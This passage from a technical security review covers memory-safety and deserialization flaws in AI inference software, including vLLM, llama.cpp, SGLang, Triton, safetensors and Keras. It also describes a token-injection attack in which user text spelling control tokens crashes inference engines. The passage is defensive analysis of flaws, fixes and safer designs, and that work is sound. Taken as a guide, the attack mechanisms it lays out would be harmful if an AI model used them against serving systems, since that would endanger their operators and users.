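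PyTorch can check the indices itself, but its developers left that check off by default because it takes time. The November 2025 vLLM advisory traces this to a change in PyTorch 2.8.0, while its successor from January 2026 gives a version around 2.0. Both could be right if the general default is old and version 2.8.0 only stopped the loader from checking on its own. In that case, vLLM lost the protection when it upgraded PyTorch, with no change to its own code. A test that loads a tensor with an invalid index and checks for an error would have revealed the loss.

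The first fix, in version 0.11.1, added a setting for prompt embeddings and left it off by default. This made the flaw unreachable by default, but turning the setting on exposed the same unchecked code. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), from 8 January, calls the fix insufficient for this reason and names 0.13.0 as the first version with the missing check. Versions 0.11.1, 0.11.2 and 0.12.0 were therefore protected from this flaw only with the setting off.

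An administrator could easily have missed this. Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* lists the January advisory and CVE-2026-56340 as the same flaw, but NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, did not receive that CVE until 20 June. Until then, for more than five months, the only CVE for this problem listed 0.11.1 as the fixed version. A scanner that checked only CVE numbers would have passed a server running 0.12.0 with prompt embeddings enabled.

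The check in 0.13.0 required every index to be non-negative and within the tensor's shape, which is the right condition. By the summer of 2026, though, vLLM could fail to apply it. The code turned on PyTorch's own check before loading a tensor and restored the earlier setting afterwards. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026), that setting belongs to the whole process, and vLLM could load several prompt embeddings from one chat request at the same time. Two loads, A and B, could then overlap as follows:

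1. Load A saves the current setting, "off", and turns the check on.
2. Load B saves the current setting, which is now "on", and leaves the check on.
3. Load A finishes and restores "off".
4. Load B reads its tensor with the check off.

Each load follows the correct procedure, so a test that sends one embedding at a time will pass. The advisory covers versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to the fix in 0.26.0, which suggests that the check worked until a later change made vLLM load the parts of a chat request in parallel. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) attributes the flaw to an incomplete fix for the original one and rates it 6.3. The rating uses a newer version of the scoring system and assumes only a small loss of availability, although the unchecked tensor reaches the same conversion function as it did in 2025.

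A check is more reliable if it depends only on the data being checked. vLLM's own code could compare a sparse tensor's indices with its shape, without relying on a setting that another thread could change. vLLM could also refuse sparse tensors altogether. Prompt embeddings contain few zeros, so a legitimate client has little reason to send them in sparse form.

### A loader with several calculations to check

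The developers of llama.cpp have repeatedly fixed integer overflows in the GGUF loader, each in a different calculation. *llama.cpp GGUF library header.n_tensors heap-based buffer overflow vulnerability* (2024), from Cisco's security research group Talos, describes an early one. The loader read the number of tensors from the file and multiplied it by 88 bytes, the size of one tensor's description. If the count was above about 2.1 × 10^17, the product did not fit in 64 bits, and the loader allocated too little memory. A check against the file's length would have rejected such a count, because no file could hold that many descriptions. The developers released a fix on 29 January 2024, the day Talos contacted them.

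Before allocating a block of memory for the weights, the loader calculates each tensor's size, rounds it up to a multiple of the file's alignment, adds up the rounded sizes and derives the block's size from the total. An overflow in any of these calculations can produce a block that is too small. In CVE-2025-53630, from July 2025, the running total wrapped around.

The 2025 fix to llama.cpp protected the calculation of the total but not the calculation after it. A total that barely fits in 64 bits is valid on its own, but adding a small amount to it can make it wrap around. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-27940 llama.cpp* (2026), which appeared eight months after the original record, describes such an overflow in `mem_size`, the size of the allocation. The overflow let the loader write at least 528 bytes from the file past the end of the block, and the entry calls it a bypass of the 2025 fix.

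An earlier calculation, which finds the size of a single tensor before the sizes are totaled, could also overflow and return far too small a value (CVE-2026-33298). A check on the sum can't detect this because the sizes are added correctly even though one of them is wrong. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) lists b7824 as the first safe build, but the fix for `mem_size` arrived in b8146, so users need b8146 or later to have both fixes.

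Developers tend to fix only the line named in an overflow report. They also need to trace every number the loader reads from the file to the allocation it affects, and check each operation along the way. Shared functions for checked multiplication and addition make this easier because reviewers can search for arithmetic that doesn't use them.

An input can sometimes bypass even a complete set of checks. In llama.cpp's RPC server, the function that rebuilt tensors from messages skipped all its bounds checks when one field was 0, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026). Anyone who could connect to the server's port could read and write the server's memory until the developers fixed the function in build b8492.

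A fix also has to reach every copy of the code. llama.cpp contains its own copy of ggml, a library that other programs use separately. Debian's *Bug#1109124* (2025) records that when the July 2025 fix came out, a Debian maintainer found it in llama.cpp's copy but not yet in the main ggml library. Debian could not simply move to the newest llama.cpp, because that version did not build with the older ggml. The maintainer planned to ask the developers to synchronise the two copies automatically whenever a CVE came in. Debian's security tracker now lists both packages as fixed, but desktop and mobile applications that include their own copy of llama.cpp each need an update too.

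### Text that spells a control token

A request can pass a server's checks and then become invalid when the server processes it. This can happen with control tokens, which a model's developers reserve for marking structure, such as the start of a user's turn or the place where an image belongs. Each control token has a number and a written form. Many tokenizers convert the written form to the reserved number wherever it occurs, even in text from a user. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning about this from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares it to SQL injection, in which a database executes part of a user's text as a command.

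*Token Injection*, presented by Ding, Xu and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, showed that text in a prompt can crash inference engines. One example was vLLM running Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images and video. For each image or video, the server lists a grid size, which gives the number of time steps, rows and columns. When the code found a video placeholder in the prompt, it took the next grid size from the list. If a message contained the placeholder's written form but no video, the code tried to read from an empty list. Python stopped the invalid access with an error, but the engine did not handle it and shut down for all its users.

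The consequences differed between engines. In NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the first such request left the engine in an inconsistent state, and a second crashed a GPU worker. Ollama, running Google's Gemma 3, accessed memory out of bounds and crashed. So the same mistake can be an ordinary error in Python code and a memory-safety flaw in compiled code.

The check that prevents these crashes compares the number of placeholders with the number of images or videos in the request. The server has to make this comparison after tokenization, because the placeholders do not exist as tokens before then. A post on vLLM's forum, *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, quotes an error message from such a comparison, which found one image and no placeholder. The check must also catch placeholders without matching media, including when the request contains no media at all. Vulners' *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via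 Special-Token Placeholders* attributes the crash to requests with placeholders but no media, for which vLLM looked up entries in empty grids.

A more thorough remedy is to keep user text from becoming control tokens. Hugging Face's tokenizer software has an option for this, but Ding and colleagues found that almost no open model uses it and that inference engines fail to start when it is on. A likely reason is that servers insert the user's message into a template that contains real control tokens, then tokenize the whole text at once. A server can avoid the conflict by tokenizing the user's message separately, with control tokens disabled, and adding the template's tokens by ID. This would also keep users from imitating the start of another speaker's turn, which counting placeholders doesn't prevent.

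The researchers reported their findings in July and August 2025. By the time of the talk, vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed the problem, while SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's inference server had not responded. The developers of MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, did not consider it a vulnerability. Meta classed it as a way for users to disrupt only their own service. Ding and colleagues also built a fuzzer to look for leaks between users' conversations. It found none, but it tested the servers only from the outside. They say the question needs deeper study.

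### Flaws that depend on timing

Some flaws leave no trace in the input, before or after tokenization. Several of them are among ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities that Cyera, the company behind the Bleeding Llama report, disclosed in August 2026. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, examined the places where llama.cpp's C++ core receives data or objects from outside: its HTTP server, its model files and the sample wrapper that connects it to Android apps. Sorted by cause, the ten look like this:

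| Cause | CVEs | What prevents it | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A size or index calculation without a range or overflow check | 2026-43627, 43628, 43629, 43630, 70638 | Checked arithmetic and bounds checks | 3 |
| One thread releases memory that another still uses | 2026-43631, 43632, 70640 | A lock or a count of current users | 2 |
| The program allocates memory with one routine and releases it with an incompatible one | 2026-43622 | Matching routines | 0 |
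| The program uses a model context that it failed to create | 2026-70639 | A test before use | 0 |

Size and index checks can stop flaws like the five in the first row. One is an unchecked multiplication in `llama_batch_init`, which allocates memory for a batch of tokens. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE numbers, traces it from build b1283 to b9058. The same mistake appeared in the Android wrapper. Another flaw is an integer underflow in DRY, an optional sampler that discourages repetition. A subtraction goes below zero and wraps around. According to MITRE's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026), a client can trigger it with an HTTP request.

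The other two flaws involve files that llama-server writes when it saves its key-value cache to load again later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a size calculation during loading that did not check for overflow. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* describes a sequence number in the same kind of file that could point past the end of an array. An attacker needs write access to the directory with the saved files, which few outsiders should have. The first flaw was still rated 9.2, so defenders should check what access an attack requires before relying on its rating.

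Input checks do little for the remaining five. VulnCheck explains that the mismatched routines corrupt the program's record of free memory even when every request is valid. In CVE-2026-70639, a damaged model file triggers the failure, but the program is missing a check of its own state after loading. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026) lists only a crash as the result.

The three flaws in the second row depend on the order of events. Two of them arise from llama-server's option to unload an idle model, which also frees the vocabulary used for tokenization. When a request arrives, a worker thread takes a lock, confirms that the model is loaded and releases the lock. It then reads the request body, which takes longer if the body is large. During that time, the main thread can reach the idle time limit and unload the model. The unloading code does not clear the vocabulary's address, so the worker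 uses the old address to tokenize the request.

The worker checked that the model was loaded, but this was no longer true by the time the worker relied on it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) lists six endpoints where the worker uses the vocabulary without going through the server's task queue. The flaw in these endpoints has its own CVE number, but Tokarev and Itach say the same repair would fix both flaws.

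That repair has to keep the model in memory until the last request finishes with it. A worker can hold the lock while it tokenizes, so that the main thread has to wait to unload the model, or the server can count the requests using the model and unload it only when the count is zero. Clearing the old address during unloading also helps but is not enough by itself. A late worker would then usually crash on the empty address, which is safer than reading released memory but still ends the service for everyone.

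There is strong evidence for the flaw, but weaker evidence that attackers can use it to execute arbitrary code. A sanitizer, which reports invalid memory operations as they happen, recorded a worker using the memory after the main thread had released it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) says that attackers can execute arbitrary code this way. Tokarev and Itach did not achieve this on the server and name further obstacles, though they report running code through the similar flaw in the Android wrapper. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* adds that a request has to arrive in a narrow window as the server goes to sleep. The option is off by default.

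In the Android case, one thread runs the model while the app's interface thread closes the chat and releases the objects that thread is using. llama.cpp's developers replaced the old wrapper in December 2025. The new one runs calls from the app's Kotlin code one at a time, but its C++ layer still has no lock, so other compiled code in the app could cause the same conflict. Tokarev and Itach therefore consider this flaw only partly fixed. Apps that copied the old sample keep the original flaw until their developers replace the copied code.

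### Reports without a fix

On 1 June 2026, Cyera's researchers tested build b9445 and found five of the ten flaws unpatched. They name four: the two idle-server flaws, the multiplication in `llama_batch_init`, and the cache restore. By elimination, the fifth is the flaw in the DRY sampler.

By Cyera's account, it reported the `llama_batch_init` overflow in July 2025, and the project closed the report without a fix in January 2026. The idle-server flaws entered the code in December 2025. Cyera reported them around April 2026, and the project closed that report about a month later, also without a fix. Cyera began asking MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, for identifiers in October 2025 and obtained them from VulnCheck in May 2026. The records became public on 6 August, so for months users who relied on CVE notices could not have learned of the flaws.

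Three of the ten CVE numbers also lie outside the range that Tokarev and Itach give at the top of their post, so a search for that range misses them. The company has published its own patches for the five open flaws, which administrators can apply without waiting for the project. For servers without these patches, Tokarev and Itach advise leaving the idle option off if the server accepts untrusted requests, and loading saved cache files only from trusted writers. Programs that call `llama_batch_init` should check the values they pass to it.

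## Which message and file formats are safe to decode?

Size and index checks examine values after a decoder has turned bytes into numbers, strings and tensors. Some decoders can run an attacker's code while decoding, before these checks can stop it.

A message type is safe to decode if it has a fixed schema, which lists the allowed fields and their types, and if those fields carry only values. The message must not contain code, let the sender choose which classes and functions the receiver loads, or refer to the receiver's memory by address or name. For example, a message containing a data type, a shape and a block of numbers can meet these conditions, but a request to build an object of a class the sender names fails them in any encoding.

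Switching to such a format prevents attacks in which the decoder runs an attacker's code while working as its developers intended. The decoder can still have bugs, such as failing to check a declared length against the data.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in serialization format, and it can save almost any Python object with a single call. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a pickle file is a small program for a simple virtual machine inside Python. Most of its instructions produce plain values such as numbers and lists. Some import a class or function by name, and others call it with arguments taken from the file.

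These instructions are meant for rebuilding objects. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments, and pickle writes both into the file. Python calls the function when someone loads the file. A tensor class might name a function that reads weights from disk. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and can choose one from Python's standard library that starts another program. The call happens before the receiving program has an object to inspect.

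Other languages have similar features. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), by the software security company JFrog, describes a flaw in the H2O machine-learning platform (CVE-2024-6960). H2O used Java's built-in object deserialization to read part of a model file, so a malicious model could also run code.

Pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. About 45% contained a pickle model, and those with only pickle models together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

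### What JSON, MessagePack and Protocol Buffers leave to check

A JSON decoder can produce only text, numbers, true or false, null, lists and named fields. JSON has no type for raw bytes, so programs often encode a tensor's data as base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes. The 602,112-byte photograph from the earlier example becomes 802,816 characters. The decoder should limit how deeply lists can nest, because many decoders call themselves once per level and can run out of stack.

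MessagePack is a binary format with similar types, plus raw bytes. Each value starts with a byte that gives its type, and longer values also declare a length. A five-byte header can declare a list of more than four billion elements, so the decoder must compare that count with the bytes left before it allocates memory. Programs can also define extension types. If a program passes the contents of one to pickle, a malicious message can run arbitrary code, a danger that MessagePack was supposed to remove.

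With Protocol Buffers, a format from Google, developers write the schema in advance and compile it into the sender and the receiver. Each value in a message has a field number, which the decoder looks up in the schema. The ONNX model format is built on Protocol Buffers. The documentation for *safetensors*, a competing format from Hugging Face, lists Protocol Buffers' limit of 2 GB per file as a drawback for models.

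None of these three formats has a built-in tensor type. A schema can require the shape to be a list of integers, but it can't require their product to match the amount of data, so the receiving program has to check this. The safetensors format does require the two to match.

| Format | What a message can contain | What the decoder must check | What the program must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
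| JSON | Text, numbers, lists, named fields | Nesting depth, number ranges, repeated names | Type and range of every field, shape against data |
| MessagePack | Similar types, raw bytes, extension types | Lengths and counts against the bytes left, nesting depth | The same, and which extension types to accept |
| Protocol Buffers | Fields from a shared schema | Lengths, field types, nesting depth | Range of every field, shape against data |
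| safetensors | Named tensors and text metadata | Header size, offsets, shape against data | Whether the names, shapes and values suit the model |

### The safetensors layout

Hugging Face developed safetensors to replace pickle for model weights. A file has three parts:

- The first eight bytes contain N, the length of the header, as an unsigned 64-bit integer with the lowest byte first.
- The next N bytes are the header, in JSON. It must begin with `{` and may end with spaces. For each tensor, it gives a name, a data type, a shape and a pair of offsets, BEGIN and END, which count from the start of the data. An optional `__metadata__` entry can hold only text.
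- The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

The library rejects headers larger than 100 MB to avoid parsing enormous JSON text. The tensors must also fill the data section without gaps or overlaps. Loading a file should therefore never take more memory than the file's size.

Suppose a file contains a tensor of shape [3, 224, 224] and then one of shape [1000], both storing four-byte numbers. Their offsets must be [0, 602112] and [602112, 606112]. If the header is 152 bytes long, the file must be exactly 8 + 152 + 606,112 = 606,272 bytes long. The loader must check that each tensor begins where the previous one ended, that END − BEGIN equals the size calculated from the shape and data type, and that the last END equals the length of the data section.

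The format doesn't check the numbers in a tensor, which can include infinities or NaN, the special value for an undefined result. A program that can't handle these values has to check for them.

### What the 2023 audit found

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library, and two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, of which none are high severity, three are medium, three are low, three are informational and one is unrated.

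Two of the medium findings concerned the size checks. The loader never compared the last END with the length of the data, so a file could contain more or less data than its header declared. The loader also multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow. In C, either mistake could have led to an out-of-bounds read. The library is written in Rust and contained no code that bypasses Rust's memory protections, so an invalid access would have stopped the program instead.

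Extra data at the end of a file can also make it valid in two formats at once, so that one program loads a harmless safetensors model from it while another loads a malicious Keras model. The auditors illustrated this with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive with four such files inside.

JSON caused a similar ambiguity. If a header contains the same tensor name twice, Hugging Face's library rejects it, Python's built-in decoder keeps the last entry, and a popular decoder for Go uses the first, so two programs could load different weights from the same file.

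The unrated finding was that the script for converting pickle models to safetensors loaded the pickle without restrictions, so converting a malicious model could run the code the user wanted to remove. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation step. Anyone who converts models from strangers should still do it on an isolated machine.

By late April, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings, some through documentation. It reversed its fix for the tenth, a ban on empty tensors, because PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. Dahlgren and colleagues also recommended replacing the JSON header with a binary one and adding a signature and a version number to the format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) still describes a JSON header. By then safetensors was the default format on the hub, and its maintainers were working with PyTorch's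 developers on using it inside PyTorch.

The title of the sponsors' announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, is more confident than the audit itself, which describes some of the flaws as significant and notes that its list may be incomplete. The audit is good evidence that safetensors files carry no code, but weaker evidence about decoder bugs, because it covered one implementation and lasted one week.

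### ShadowMQ: pickle over the network

Pickle is a risk in network messages as well as in model files. Inference servers that run on several GPUs or machines often pass messages between their processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and immediately unpickles it. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack called this function on a network socket without authentication, so anyone who could connect to the socket could run code on the server.

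Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, from November 2025, traces nearly identical code through several other projects. Developers had copied whole files from one engine to another. The vulnerable file in the SGLang inference engine begins with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both for its Max Server. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers. These sockets are not necessarily all vulnerable, because many other programs use ZeroMQ and not all of them unpickle what they receive.

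The projects chose different fixes. DigiconAsia, a technology news site, lists the fixed versions of Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-60455* lists the fixed version of Max Server.

| Project | CVE | Fix | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | 2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle, in 0.0.41 | Fixed |
| vLLM | 2025-30165 | A new engine, V1, became the default | Old V0 engine still vulnerable |
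| TensorRT-LLM | 2025-23254 | Message authentication, in 0.18.2 | Fixed for senders without the key |
| Modular Max Server | 2025-60455 | MessagePack instead of pickle, in 25.6.0 | Fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Vulnerable |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete changes | Vulnerable |

The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) adds that the developers of ZeroMQ's Python library addressed the issue there as well.

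JSON and MessagePack take away a message's ability to run code. NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM instead restricts whose messages the server accepts. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short code, called an HMAC, for each message. The receiver recomputes the code and discards the message if the two codes differ. This works only if the receiver compares the codes before unpickling the message and the key stays secret. According to an SGLang developer, TensorRT-LLM creates the key when the server starts and passes it to the other machines in an environment variable. A flaw that discloses environment variables, as Ollama's GGUF flaw did, could therefore give an attacker the key, and an attacker who controls one of the server's machines already has it.

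### SGLang's attempts to restrict pickle

The problem has lasted longest in SGLang, whose developers tried to keep pickle and restrict what it could load. In March 2026, CERT/CC published three more SGLang CVEs. CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 concerned pickle messages on network sockets, in optional features for generating images and for splitting work between machines. CVE-2026-3989 concerned a script that developers run by hand to replay saved crash data.

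In the public discussion *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989* (zwang86, 2026), a contributor proposed fixing all three with SafeUnpickler, a class that compares each name in a pickle with lists of allowed and forbidden names. In the contributor's benchmark, the check added 300 to 500 nanoseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the milliseconds that a network message or a model's computation takes.

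The objection was that the lists could not be made complete. A reviewer showed a bypass written by the AI model Claude and predicted that each fix would be followed by a new bypass. The contributor agreed, withdrew the changes to the network code and kept only the one to the script. MessagePack would replace pickle in the network code later, which takes more work because some messages contain tensors, a type MessagePack doesn't have. The reviewer preferred message authentication because it would also protect other parts of SGLang that use pickle.

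CERT/CC's note lists version 0.5.10 as the fix for these vulnerabilities and cites this change among its references, but the change fixed only the script. Administrators who use either network feature should confirm that their version no longer unpickles those messages, rather than rely on the version number.

*Three RCEs in SGLang*, published in May 2026 by the security research group Antiproof, points out that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide makes the server listen on all network interfaces. This weakens another reviewer's argument that the CVEs overstated the danger because inference servers usually run on private networks. Antiproof also reported another socket that unpickled messages (CVE-2026-7301) and a request field that accepted serialized Python functions (CVE-2026-7304).

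The request field shows why checking the outer format is not enough. The request is JSON, and the field holds JSON text containing a string that the server decodes with dill, an extension of pickle. A filter that only checks for valid JSON would accept the request. The feature is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends it for two popular models. Antiproof published two months after reporting the problem to SGLang's maintainers, who had not responded by then.

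The reviewer's prediction about SafeUnpickler came true in July. OSV's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) describes how an attacker could bypass SafeUnpickler's incomplete list of forbidden names without logging in, through an endpoint that loads adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). The entry covers versions up to 0.5.15 and lists no fixed version.

CERT/CC also described an unprotected socket (CVE-2026-14890) in SGLang's backup system for models whose parts run on different machines. No patch was available. By August 2026, SGLang's developers had started to replace pickle with MessagePack throughout the code. CERT/CC advises administrators to set `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false and keep the server's ports unreachable from untrusted networks until that work is finished.

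### Memory that a client can name

A message that contains only text and numbers can still be unsafe if one of those values refers to the receiver's memory. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes such a case in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334).

Sending large tensors over a network connection is slow, so Triton lets a client put a tensor in shared memory, a region that several processes can access, and tell the server the region's name. Triton's Python backend also used shared memory internally. Its C++ part and the separate process that runs the model's Python code exchanged messages through their own region.

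Clients needed only the name of the backend's internal memory region to access it. The name was long and random, but Triton could include it in an error message to a client. Triton also did not check whether a region named by a client was the client's own or an internal one. A client that learned the name could therefore use ordinary requests to make the server read from and write to the backend's private memory.

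The backend used the contents of that memory without checking them. Besides tensors, the region held a message queue and structures with pointers, which are memory addresses that the C++ code follows. Altered pointers could make the code access memory outside the region. Wiz concluded that an attacker could take over the server this way, but withheld the details.

NVIDIA released the fix on 4 August 2025, less than three months after Wiz's report. Administrators need version 25.07 or later of both the server and the Python backend.

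A safer design keeps a table of the regions that clients may use and rejects every other name, even a correct one. Removing the name from the error message would not have been enough, because the name could leak in some other way. Internal messages can also carry offsets instead of pointers, because the receiver can compare an offset with the size of the region but cannot easily tell whether a pointer is valid.

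### Restricted loading as a compromise

Many existing models are available only as pickles, so PyTorch's developers added a restricted loader. With `weights_only=True`, the default since version 2.6, PyTorch still reads a pickle but accepts only the few classes and functions needed to rebuild tensors and simple values. An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden names because it blocks functions that nobody thought to forbid.

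The restriction has failed in several ways. CVE-2025-32434 let a malicious file run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier despite the setting. The January 2026 flaw described earlier let a checkpoint corrupt memory. In vLLM's CVE-2025-62164, the restricted loader accepted a sparse tensor with invalid indices, because an allowlist of types does not check the values inside an allowed type.

JFrog found another gap in TorchScript, PyTorch's format for saving a model as a program that runs without Python. Such a program could call PyTorch's save function and overwrite files on the user's machine, even if the user had loaded it with `weights_only=True`. That setting restricts only loading, and the program overwrote the files later, when the user ran the model.

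The setting also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined pickle files from 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories, without running them. In 219 repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a class or function outside PyTorch's list. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries, such as the language-processing library flair, turn the restriction off so that their models load. A user who calls flair's loading function gets no protection from PyTorch's safer default.

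Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to solve this problem. It analyses a library's source code to find out which classes and functions a given type of model needs, then writes an allowlist for that type. The allowlist has two parts, a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of what it may call. During loading, PickleBall replaces a forbidden item with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it, so a harmless model can still load if it doesn't need that item.

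The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. It loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, blocked all of the malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's restricted loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. However, the researchers deliberately chose libraries that add their own classes, which PyTorch's list of allowed classes does not cover, so the difference would probably be smaller on an ordinary selection of models.

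The perfect blocking rate also calls for some caution. Of the 84 malicious models tested, scanners had already found 82 on Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners, not PickleBall. All 84 called functions that no model should need. An attacker who knew the allowlist could try to combine permitted functions in a harmful way, which PickleBall does not prevent. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack and leave the question open. About one in five harmless models did not load, and a user who needs one of them will be tempted to switch the protection off.

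### JSON files that name code

Replacing pickle with JSON doesn't help if the JSON specifies which code the loader runs. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in Keras and Skops. Both restore a complete model, not just its weights, from an archive with a JSON description, and their developers advertised this as a secure way to load models. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that allowed code execution.

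A Keras file names the class of each layer, and the loader imports that class and creates the layer. Keras's safe mode, on by default, was meant to keep files from running code, but the loader still accepted functions from outside Keras as layers (CVE-2025-1550). Version 3.9 limited imports to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found that Keras's own functions were enough for an attack, because a file could use one of them to turn safe mode off (CVE-2025-9906). In response, the developers required each imported object to be of a type that Keras can save, and blocked several functions by name.

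The third flaw in Keras needed no such trick, because Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a user loaded a file in the older HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to treat this as a vulnerability and told the researchers that it did not consider safe mode a security boundary. The Keras developers fixed it anyway in version 3.11.3.

Skops saves models from scikit-learn, a library for classical machine learning. Before loading a file, it lists the unfamiliar types and asks the user to approve them. In two of its three flaws (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413), Skops checked one name but used another to choose which function to use, so a user could approve a harmless type and unknowingly load something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. In the third flaw, Skops silently fell back to joblib, a pickle-based format, when it generated a model's documentation page.

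Encoding a message with Protocol Buffers does not make it safe if the message describes a program. TensorFlow's SavedModel format uses Protocol Buffers to store a graph of operators, and some TensorFlow operators can read and write files. Digregorio and colleagues therefore class SavedModel with formats that allow code execution by design. ONNX also stores a graph, but its standard set of operators is much more limited. The safety of such a file depends on which operators the runtime will execute.

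### Bugs that remain in the decoder

A data-only format still needs a decoder, and a larger decoder has more room for mistakes. According to Hugging Face's documentation, an early version of safetensors had roughly 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, a general scientific data format that Keras used for years. The documentation also lists use-after-free flaws in HDF5's library. Archives also need path checks. MLeap, a library for deploying models, unpacked ZIP files without checking that each file's path stayed inside the destination folder, so a model archive could overwrite files elsewhere (CVE-2023-5245).

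JFrog, which found the MLeap flaw, advises against loading any untrusted model, even one in safetensors format. Its examples of flaws in supposedly safe formats only weakly support that advice, because they involve TorchScript and a zipped SavedModel, which both contain programs.

*safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* reports a flaw in a December 2025 version of safetensors-cpp, a separate C and C++ decoder for the safetensors format. The function that returns a tensor's data checks where the data begins, but not where it ends or whether its length matches the shape. In the report's test file, the header declares one million four-byte numbers, but only four bytes of data follow. The function returns an address without a length, so a program that relies on the declared shape would read almost 4 MB past the end of the data.

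Hugging Face's own library rejects a safetensors file if a tensor's offsets don't match the size calculated from its shape and data type. It already made this check at the time of the 2023 audit. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended publishing a set of test files so that developers could confirm that every safetensors decoder accepts and rejects the same ones. That set should include a file with mismatched offsets, and developers who write or adopt another decoder should test it with such a file before relying on it.

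## What is gained by disabling custom operators, decoders and optional features?

Removing an operator, decoder or optional feature protects a runtime from every flaw in that code, including those that nobody has found yet. This helps only if an attacker could have reached the code, and the runtime can no longer do what the code was for.

### Why decoders carry more risk than arithmetic

Input to an image decoder is harder to check in advance than input to an arithmetic operator. The memory accesses of an operator such as matrix multiplication follow from the shapes of its tensors and a few settings, so a programmer can check them in a few lines of code before the kernel starts. A compressed image contains its own width and height, the lengths of its segments and the tables for unpacking them, and the decoder can read some of these values only after it has unpacked others. A size check at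 the server's boundary won't find a contradiction among these values, because 50,000 bytes of damaged JPEG data still form a valid tensor of 50,000 bytes.

TensorFlow has operators that decode images and audio, and others that parse serialized records, which store examples as Protocol Buffers messages. Its maintainers judged which formats are safe by the security history of each decoding library. Their list leaves out JPEG, which TensorFlow can decode and many clients use for photographs, and everything in tensorflow-io, an add-on library for further formats. TensorFlow's `decode_png` operator also accepts JPEG data, so a client can reach the JPEG decoder on a server meant to accept only PNG, unless the server checks the file's first bytes before calling the operator.

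An application usually has to decode an image file into a tensor of pixels before passing it to an ONNX model. ONNX Runtime Extensions is a separate library of custom operators, which are operators added to a runtime by a library. Some of them decode images or audio, and others split text into tokens. A developer can use them to put all the input preparation into the model file, so that a client's compressed image goes straight into the library's compiled code. An application that does not load the library can't run these operators, but it still has to decode images somewhere. Leaving the library out therefore reduces the risk only if the other decoder is safer or runs in its own process.

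Arithmetic operators have memory-safety flaws too. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists a heap overflow in the operator that computes gradients for average pooling, a step that shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values. TensorFlow's developers fixed it in versions 2.11.1 and 2.12.0. Serving a finished model doesn't require gradients, so a runtime built only for serving could have left this operator out. It would still need the ordinary pooling operators its models use. GitLab's *TensorFlow has segfault in array_ops.upper_bound* describes a flaw in one of these operators, fractional pooling, which could lead to a crash or remote code execution.

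### Operators that read files and use the network

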